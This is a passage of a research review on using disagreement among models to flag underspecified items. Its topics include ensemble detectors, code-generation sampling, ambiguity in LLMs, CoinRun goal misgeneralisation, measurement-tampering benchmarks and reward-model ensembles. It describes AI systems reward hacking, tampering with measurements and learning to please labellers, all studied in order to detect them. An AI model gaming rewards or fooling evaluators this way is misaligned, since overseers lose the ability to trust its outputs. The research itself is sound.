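| SED | Diversity | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED did best on all four sets. Disagreement within a deep ensemble was a poor signal because its members rarely disagreed. But a single network's confidence already separated the new categories well, and SED added only 0.019 on iNaturalist and 0.032 on OpenImages.

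The choice of score mattered too. Rubinstein and colleagues tried mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, a common measure of disagreement on a single input, but it reached only 0.503 to 0.586 with SED's members. Adding members did not always help either, and in one comparison, going from five to 50 reduced the AUROC for mild corruption from 0.686 to 0.600.

### Five answers to every image

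The SED results come from two ensembles, one chosen as the best at detecting corruption and the other as the best at detecting new categories. The corruption detector averaged 5.00 different answers per image on both corrupted and ordinary validation images, so flagging any disagreement would have marked nearly every image. Only the graded score was informative, and its differences were small. It averaged 3.98 on ordinary images, 4.16 under mild corruption and 4.46 under strong corruption.

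When five members give five different answers, at most one can be right, so the members' average accuracy on ordinary images was at most about 20%. Their combined answer was right 1.0% of the time. These networks were too inaccurate to belong to any reasonable near-optimal set, so their disagreement doesn't show which cases the labels leave undecided.

The ensemble chosen for new categories worked much better. It kept 82.9% accuracy and averaged 1.36 distinct answers per ordinary image, compared with 4.68 on iNaturalist and 4.11 on OpenImages. Its members therefore disagreed on between 9% and 36% of ordinary images, depending on how many answers each disputed image received, and on at least 92% of iNaturalist images. If 100 of 1,000 images came from iNaturalist and the rest were ordinary, flagging every image on which members disagreed would have a precision between 22% and 55%.

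A user has to know which kind of unusual image to expect before choosing between these two ensembles. Rubinstein and colleagues chose them by their results on the test sets. Someone looking for undecided items would need examples of such items to choose the same way, and would also have to check accuracy on source data to avoid picking the first kind of ensemble.

One of the images with the highest disagreement scores is a cartoon labelled "cowboy hat" that could also fairly be labelled "comic book". The members' disagreement here may reflect a real ambiguity, but the ambiguity lies in the labelling convention, and competent people could choose either label.

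### When a language model settles on one reading

A user can look for disagreement in a language model without training anything, by sending the same request several times and comparing the answers. As in a deep ensemble, nothing rewards difference, and here the answers even come from the same weights. Several code-writing systems treat differences among sampled programs as a sign that the request was unclear. An unclear request differs slightly from an undecided item, because the information is missing from the request rather than from the training labels. In both cases, though, several readings fit what is known, and the question is whether the model's outputs reveal this.

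Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with three models from 2025. One of their examples asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed every time that this meant the largest number, so comparing its programs would have given no warning that the benchmark's tests expected the largest whole number.

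For a systematic test, they used versions of MBPP, a benchmark of 378 short programming tasks, with the task descriptions made deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled up to ten programs for each task and ran them on the same inputs. If all the programs gave the same outputs, the model had collapsed onto one reading. The table gives the percentage of tasks where this happened.

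| Task descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.8 | 50.3 | 73.0 |
| Incomplete | 66.1 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| Contradictory | 64.6 | 57.1 | 57.4 |

Disagreement among ten samples therefore detected only 27% to 50% of the faulty descriptions. On average, the programs varied more for faulty descriptions than for the original ones, by a factor of 2.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on many tasks with faulty descriptions they did not vary at all.

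Collapse is harmless if the model happens to choose the intended reading, but often it did not. On 23% to 55% of the faulty MBPP descriptions, all ten programs behaved alike and all were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of the original ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the rate was 18% to 32% with the original descriptions, and making them vaguer hardly changed it. Richter and Papadakis relate this high rate to the difficulty of the problems. Programs can thus agree on a wrong answer because the task is too hard, as well as because it is unclear.

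Sampling more programs helps, but slowly. If k samples all behave alike, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next one differs is at most ε, where

k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

At 95% confidence, ten matching programs show only that other readings make up less than 26% of what the model would produce. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 300 samples per task. For GPT-4.1-mini, increasing the samples from ten to 25 reduced consistent wrong answers on the original MBPP tasks from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes sampling more random, reduced them from 15.1% to 10.3%. No number of samples will reveal a reading that the description allows but the model never produces.

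These failures also affect systems that ask the user for clarification when the sampled programs differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated one, using another language model, which knew the intended program, to answer the questions. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 36.4% correct to 51.3%, still well below its 75.8% on the original descriptions. For 23.0% of the tasks, the programs agreed from the start but were wrong, so the system asked no questions. When it did ask, the questions were about differences among its own programs. If two wrong programs differed only in some unusual case, it asked about that case rather than the mistake they shared.

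### Asking for the readings directly

If repeated answers don't show that a question is ambiguous, a user could ask the model to list the possible readings. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for different clarifications of a question, merge those that mean the same, and measure how widely the rest are spread. For "When did the series The Office end?", the list might include the American and British versions.

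Earlier methods also compared the answers to each clarification. Nahum and colleagues point out that this mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge. A model that has learned only the American date may give it for both clarifications, which makes the question look clear. A model may also answer two wordings of the same question differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. In 62% of the settings they compared, leaving out the answers significantly reduced the correlation between the scores for ambiguity and missing knowledge.

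The resulting detector is cleaner but still weak. Its AUROC averaged 0.633 over three benchmarks, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Models asked to list readings omit some and invent others.

Training can improve the lists. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write out each reading of a request with its own answer. The reward for ambiguous requests was the share of valid answers the model covered, and the reward for clear requests fell with each unnecessary alternative. The table shows results on Ambrosia, where the model turns questions into database queries, and Abg-CoQA, where it answers questions about a passage.

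| Measure | Ambrosia, prompted (%) | Ambrosia, trained (%) | Abg-CoQA, prompted (%) | Abg-CoQA, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests with every valid answer found | 3.8 | 74.1 | 45.5 | 61.0 |
| Precision of answers on clear requests | 18.8 | 74.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |

On Abg-CoQA, the trained model still gave many unnecessary alternatives for clear questions, so flagging every question for which it gives more than one reading would often raise false alarms. On another database benchmark it had not trained on, it found every valid answer for 49.1% of questions, compared with 9.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on Ambrosia. Saparina and Lapata also found that drawing separate samples did not recover the missing readings, which agrees with the results on code.

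Their method learns from requests for which people have already supplied several valid answers. The easy-to-hard setting lacks this information, since nobody has marked the cases where the competing rules give different answers.

A language model could instead list the rules themselves. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on puzzles where all the hypotheses that fit the observations are known, such as the causal graphs consistent with a few interventions. On puzzles with 160 valid graphs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid graphs. But in 160 attempts each, they found only 71%, 72% and 58% of them, because they repeated themselves.

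The models tended to miss the more complex hypotheses. In one comparison where the hypotheses were logical expressions, none of the seven models found a valid expression with more than three operators. Chen and colleagues describe this as a simplicity bias, much like the one in image classifiers. Asking for hypotheses of a stated complexity helped Grok-4 find 17% of the complex ones, but several stronger models found fewer hypotheses overall when asked this way. Tripling the number of samples did not reliably help. A hypothesis that a model proposes once in 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 attempts. If "is correct" is a more complicated rule than "looks correct to the labeller", it may well be missing from the list.

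### Telling the causes apart

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether uncertainty scores can separate different kinds of hard question. It presents 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. The researchers applied 16 uncertainty scores to five language models and measured how well each score ranked bad answers as more uncertain than good ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. Any answer to an incomplete question counted as bad unless it asked for clarification.

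| Uncertainty score | Single answer | Several acceptable answers | Single answer and incomplete | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency of samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. All 16 scores worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, and less well when questions had several acceptable answers or were incomplete. Having several acceptable answers raised uncertainty even when the model was right. A model that divides its probability equally among five good answers gives each only 0.2, so its samples will differ even though they are all correct. On incomplete questions, the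 models nearly always picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines this second failure, which it calls "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when the entropy of an input's possible meanings is above one threshold and the entropy of the model's output is below another, lower one. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can calculate the entropy of the possible meanings from the model's outputs alone.

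A separate estimate of ambiguity can help uncertainty scores predict errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Adding ambiguity labels, from either people or a classifier, improved error prediction for some scores by more than ten points out of 100.

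Another option is to compare different models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. On benchmarks of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this measure indicated errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. It is useful for finding gaps in one model's knowledge that another can fill. But two models that had both learned "looks correct to the labeller" would assign fairly high probability to each other's mistakes.

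The evidence for disagreement as a detector is therefore strongest for unfamiliar images and for questions that a model cannot answer, where a single model's confidence already works fairly well. It doesn't yet show that disagreement can pick out undecided items from the rest. The digit-and-vehicle images would allow a direct test with four groups of target images. The first group would break the pairing of digits and vehicles, the second would keep the pairing but add blur, the third would have partly random labels, and the fourth would be too degraded for any network to read. A good detector would flag only the first group. SED's corruption detector, which disagreed even on clean validation images, would probably fail on the second group, and repeated sampling from one trained network would probably fail on the first.

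## What has been shown on rewards, tampered measurements and hard tasks for language models?

ACE comes from a research programme on concept extrapolation by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman at the company Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of the programme's main posts, describes this as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives two examples. The concept of mass needs extending once we learn that the world follows special relativity, and a hot dog classifier has to extend its concept when it meets a new combination of sausage and bread.

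Daniels and colleagues turn this into a testable problem. The task is to reproduce the intended concept on the target data, using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. These data may not determine the answer, so the researchers treat a diverse set of hypotheses as an intermediate goal.

### Getting the coin or going right

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests ACE on an agent that plays a simple platform game. The agent starts each level at the far left and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin. The level ends if the agent hits lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time steps. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. In the test levels, the coin can be anywhere, and the agent receives no reward information.

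A standard agent was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The ACE agent also explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "go to the right" and the other "get the coin".

A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For another version, a person compared a high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct reward. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels. The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each agent got the coin.

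| Agent | Got the coin (%) | Gain over moving right (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The first row is included for comparison because an agent that heads right picks up many coins on the way. The standard agent does slightly better than that, probably because it is skilled at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the standard agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

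With so many test levels, the random choice of levels could shift a score by only about half a point. But the paper reports one score per agent and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. It also doesn't compare the ACE agent with one trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, so it is unclear whether the ACE agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels because its reward function was inaccurate or because the levels were hard to play. Part of the ACE agent's lead may also come from practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't have.

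Armstrong and colleagues call ACE "proprietary" and give no loss function, so outsiders cannot check the method. The loss that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025, with a patent pending, is for classifiers with two labels. They describe ACE as a class of algorithms, so the CoinRun agent may have used a different algorithm.

The prudent agent also benefits from the game's two goals being compatible, since it can collect the coin and then go right. Suppose instead that one reward is 1 for a correct answer and the other is 1 for an answer that looks correct. The average is 1 for an answer that is both and 0.5 for an answer that is only one of them. A prudent agent would look for answers that are both, but if it found none, it would have no preference between a correct answer that looks wrong and a wrong answer that looks right. Asking a person to choose the reward avoids this problem in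 CoinRun because anyone can recognize a picture of success, and the new levels are no harder to judge than the old ones.

Diversification may be unnecessary if a reliable reward is available in the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that should find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average return at most 0.005 below the best possible, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best may produce this mouse.

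Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return, which would be mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse within 0.01 of the best result against this adversary is also within 0.01 of the best return on any later mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were better than ordinary training at preventing the mouse from learning the wrong goal, but they did not always prevent it. The proof assumes a reliable reward in the mazes that distinguish the two goals. In the easy-to-hard setting, the corresponding cases are the hard items, for which nobody has a reliable reward.

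### Detecting tampered measurements

A test on language models comes closer to the easy-to-hard setting. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. The measurements are always right on the trusted examples, which stand for cases that people understand. The untrusted examples are harder and include what Roger and colleagues call fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. In a real positive, every measurement is positive and the outcome did occur.

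The competing rules, "the outcome occurred" and "all the measurements are positive", agree on every trusted example and conflict on the fake positives. Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC for telling real from fake positives in the untrusted data. Both kinds come from this harder data, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally hard.

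Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets, with eight random seeds. In Diamond in a Vault, each example is a short computer program that may remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks report whether the diamond seems to be there. There are 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% real positives. In Generated Stories, which has only 3,825 training examples, each example is a story about an AI with a profit target. GPT-4 labeled what three audits would find and whether the company really met the target, so even the "true" outcomes are a model's estimates. The language models tested were small by 2025 standards, with 350 million parameters for the programs (CodeGen-350M) and about a billion for the stories (Pythia-1B).

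ACE treated all the untrusted examples as unlabelled and did not use their measurements. Daniels and colleagues set ACE's lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1, close to the share of fake positives, which they put at about 10%. A user would not normally know that share.

Daniels and colleagues also knew the direction of the error. In this benchmark the measurements can be positive when the outcome is negative, but the reverse almost never happens. They therefore kept only one disagreement group in the ACE loss, so that one head learned to answer "no" on the selected examples and the other "yes". The head that answers "no" has to be the one for the true outcome, so they could choose it without any target labels. This is the same idea as in the earlier case of a labeller who accepts too many answers, where the user favours the stricter head. The shortcut would fail if the measurements could err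 in both directions, because the stricter head would sometimes be wrong.

ACE ranks all the examples in a batch against each other, but with a language model, a large batch may not fit in memory. Daniels and colleagues therefore ran the whole batch through the model without calculating gradients and stored the outputs. They then reran the batch in small pieces, this time with gradients, combining each piece's new outputs with the stored outputs for the rest.

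They compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

- One baseline trains a classifier on the trusted examples alone.
- Another baseline predicts whether all the measurements will be positive, in the hope that the model is less confident about fake positives.
- "Probing for evidence of tampering" trains a simple classifier on a model's internal features. It learns to separate untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements, some positive and some negative, from trusted ones.

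Probing did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of probing on the programs. On the stories, it did worse than probing but much better than both baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

The mix rate may explain part of DivDis's shortfall. All the measurements are positive in 50% of the untrusted programs, and the diamond is present in 40%. Two rules with these frequencies would have no mutual information if they disagreed on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of the programs, but these two disagree on only 10%.

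The scores also depend on details of the set-up. Roger and colleagues had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the model that predicts the measurements explain the gap, and they advise against comparing the two sets of results directly.

This experiment helps show whether disagreement can flag undecided cases. When all the measurements are positive, the lenient head should always answer "yes", so ranking examples by the strict head's answers is much the same as ranking them by disagreement. On the programs, then, disagreement separated nearly all the undecided cases from settled cases in the same harder data, which none of the image experiments showed.

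However, ACE's strict head could have scored well by learning to detect unusual programs rather than missing diamonds, since the fake positives may have been stranger than the real ones. Roger and colleagues trained another probe only to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, with no information about which measurements were wrong. This probe still told real from fake positives accurately on the programs, and it beat the simple baselines on the stories.

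The evaluation data make it harder to rule this out. Roger and colleagues left out real positives in which at least one measurement would have stayed positive without the diamond, because a detector for either missing diamonds or tampering would be useful in practice. But the two kinds of detector would differ most on these omitted programs.

Daniels and colleagues have a related worry about the tampering data. Everything in the untrusted set is harder, whereas the source and target data in their image experiments differed mainly in how often the two features conflicted. The heads may therefore disagree more easily on the tampering data, even where the correct rules agree. Daniels and colleagues have not tested the remedy described earlier, which penalises differences between the network's features on the two sets.

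Ordinary training on easy examples was not a safe alternative. Roger and colleagues found that some probes trained on the trusted, easy stories scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones, meaning they usually rated fake positives above real ones.

ACE's main advantage over probing may be in cases the experiment did not include. Probing needs examples with inconsistent measurements, and Daniels and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated system might never produce any. ACE doesn't use the inconsistency, so it could still run on data without such examples. It also needs only one measurement that is reliable on easy cases. This would be useful if people can't build several robust measurements for most important tasks, as one reader suspects in a review of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post that summarises the benchmark.

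### Reward models that disagree by accident

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. If the language model finds answers that score well but that people would not like, more training makes its answers worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and be cautious where their scores differ.

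The scores can be combined in several ways. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another answer scores of 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6 compared with 5. The first has the higher minimum, 5 compared with 1. The first also ranks higher if we subtract 0.1 times the variance from the average, because the second drops to 4.73 while the first stays at 5.

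Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared these three approaches in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a separate "gold" reward model in place of real preferences. All three almost always did better than a single reward model. When the system chose the best-scoring of many answers, they saw no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but averaging did overoptimise when 25% of the labels were noisy. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but removing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

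*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) connects reward hacking with underspecification. Training a language model to score higher on one reward model did not improve its score from another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models helped, and they helped more when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Even the better ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes, which the language model exploited.

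*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs for reward-model ensembles, including separate output heads on a shared network, small sets of added weights for each member, and averaging the members' parameters. It also mentions work that stresses diversity in the reward signals. Most of these ensembles, however, have the same weakness as a deep ensemble. Their members differ because of random seeds, architectures or training conditions, and no training term rewards them for scoring new answers differently. The two reward functions in CoinRun are unusual because a method deliberately made them different.

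Reward models can differ widely even when they aren't trained to. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models' scores for the same answer to a question about who created Superman varied widely. The models may still agree about quality, because preference data show only which of two answers to a prompt is better. One model could score the two answers 5 and 3 and another could score them 1 and −1 without any conflict. It would be more informative to compare the models by the difference in their scores for two answers to the same prompt.

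Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to make training cautious. They penalise the language model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour on answers where the ten scores vary more. In a simulated choice among three answers, ignoring the variance gave a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, which chose at random. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. The theory assumes that each score is the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero, so it doesn't cover mistakes that all ten models share.

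### What disagreement among judges leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared mistakes matter. They consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models that score answers. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. If the judges' scores are on a common scale, the error in the panel's average score has variance

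σ² [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ],

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores within the panel, is

σ² (1 − ρ) (J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². Averaging the judges cancels the errors that show up as disagreement and leaves the others in place. In an experiment with four judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Under the formula, this corresponds to ρ = 0.56, with about a third of the error variance appearing as disagreement and the other two thirds remaining in the average. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

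They also prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. Suppose four judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer's true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 and all four judges overrated it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a reliable check of the answer. This agrees with the earlier result that unanimity proves an answer right only if one of the hypotheses is the intended rule.

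Searching among more answers makes shared errors more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how far the score is likely to overstate an answer's quality when a system picks the best-scoring of K answers. Apart from a constant offset for each prompt, the bound grows in proportion to √(log K), so going from two answers to 32 multiplies it by √5, or about 2.2.

In a test on school mathematics problems, panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. With 32 answers to choose from, the plain average picked a correct one for 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have done so for about 37%. Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found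 that collecting new preference labels where reward models disagreed worked no better than collecting them at random, and that the models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors.

Using judges from different developers does not remove shared errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base was trained without access to correct answers, using judgements from itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability the judges gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with further training while the reward kept rising.

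Averaging logarithms tends to give a low reward to a solution that fools only some of the judges. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is −1.23, whereas if all four give it 0.5, the average is higher, at −0.69. The wrong solutions that earned high rewards late in training were therefore probably ones for which no judge gave "Yes" a very low probability, so disagreement would not have flagged them.

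Training the judges to disagree might help, because one of them could then learn a rule that none learned by default. But that judge would have to reject the wrong solutions for reasons it did not also apply to the correct ones.

### Direct tests on easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong tasks

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a standard easy-to-hard or weak-to-strong task for language models. In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. Daniels and colleagues list both kinds of task as future applications of ACE, along with monitoring untrusted models in use.

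Roger and colleagues' benchmark includes a dataset that would suit an easy-to-hard test, although Daniels and colleagues did not use it. Each example is a computer function with its test results, and the task is to judge whether the function is correct. The trusted functions have at most four lines, and any incorrect ones fail all their tests. The untrusted set also contains fake positives, which are incorrect functions that pass every listed test.

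None of the methods Roger and colleagues tried on this dataset closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a model trained on the true answers, and the baselines did better than the probes. Their two-billion-parameter model struggled with the task even when trained on the true answers, which suggests that many of the functions were probably beyond its ability rather than undecided. Today's models are much better at judging code and would make this a more informative test.

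Friedl and colleagues use a similar example to illustrate their proof that correct feedback cannot guarantee an honest agent. An engineer labels code, all of it correctly, but a model could learn to predict what the engineer would say, which differs from the truth when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Training is ambiguous between two goals when the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. If the training method can return any agent that behaves optimally in training, it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The standard CoinRun agent did much the same when it ran past the coin.

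This result depends on the training method not favouring any of the agents that do equally well in training. Real training is biased, for example towards simplicity, which could make the right goal more or less likely. A method that examines a model's internal workings could also distinguish agents that behave identically in training.

The argument also applies to diversification, because choosing between the hypotheses it returns still requires further information. The choice relied on a person's answer about two images in CoinRun and on the known direction of the error in the tampering experiment.

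Weak-to-strong tasks add a difficulty because the weaker model's labels are often wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that behaves optimally in training will reproduce the evaluator's judgements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. A rule that predicts the weak model's label fits all 1,000, but a rule that predicts the correct label fits only 950. ACE trains both heads to fit the source labels, so it pushes both away from the correct label on those 50 items.

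A tolerance of 5% would return "is correct" to the near-optimal set, but it would also let in every other rule that contradicts up to 50 of the labels. Researchers could instead keep only the items that the weak model labels reliably and treat the rest as unlabelled. That would turn the task into an easy-to-hard one, but they would first have to know which labels to trust.
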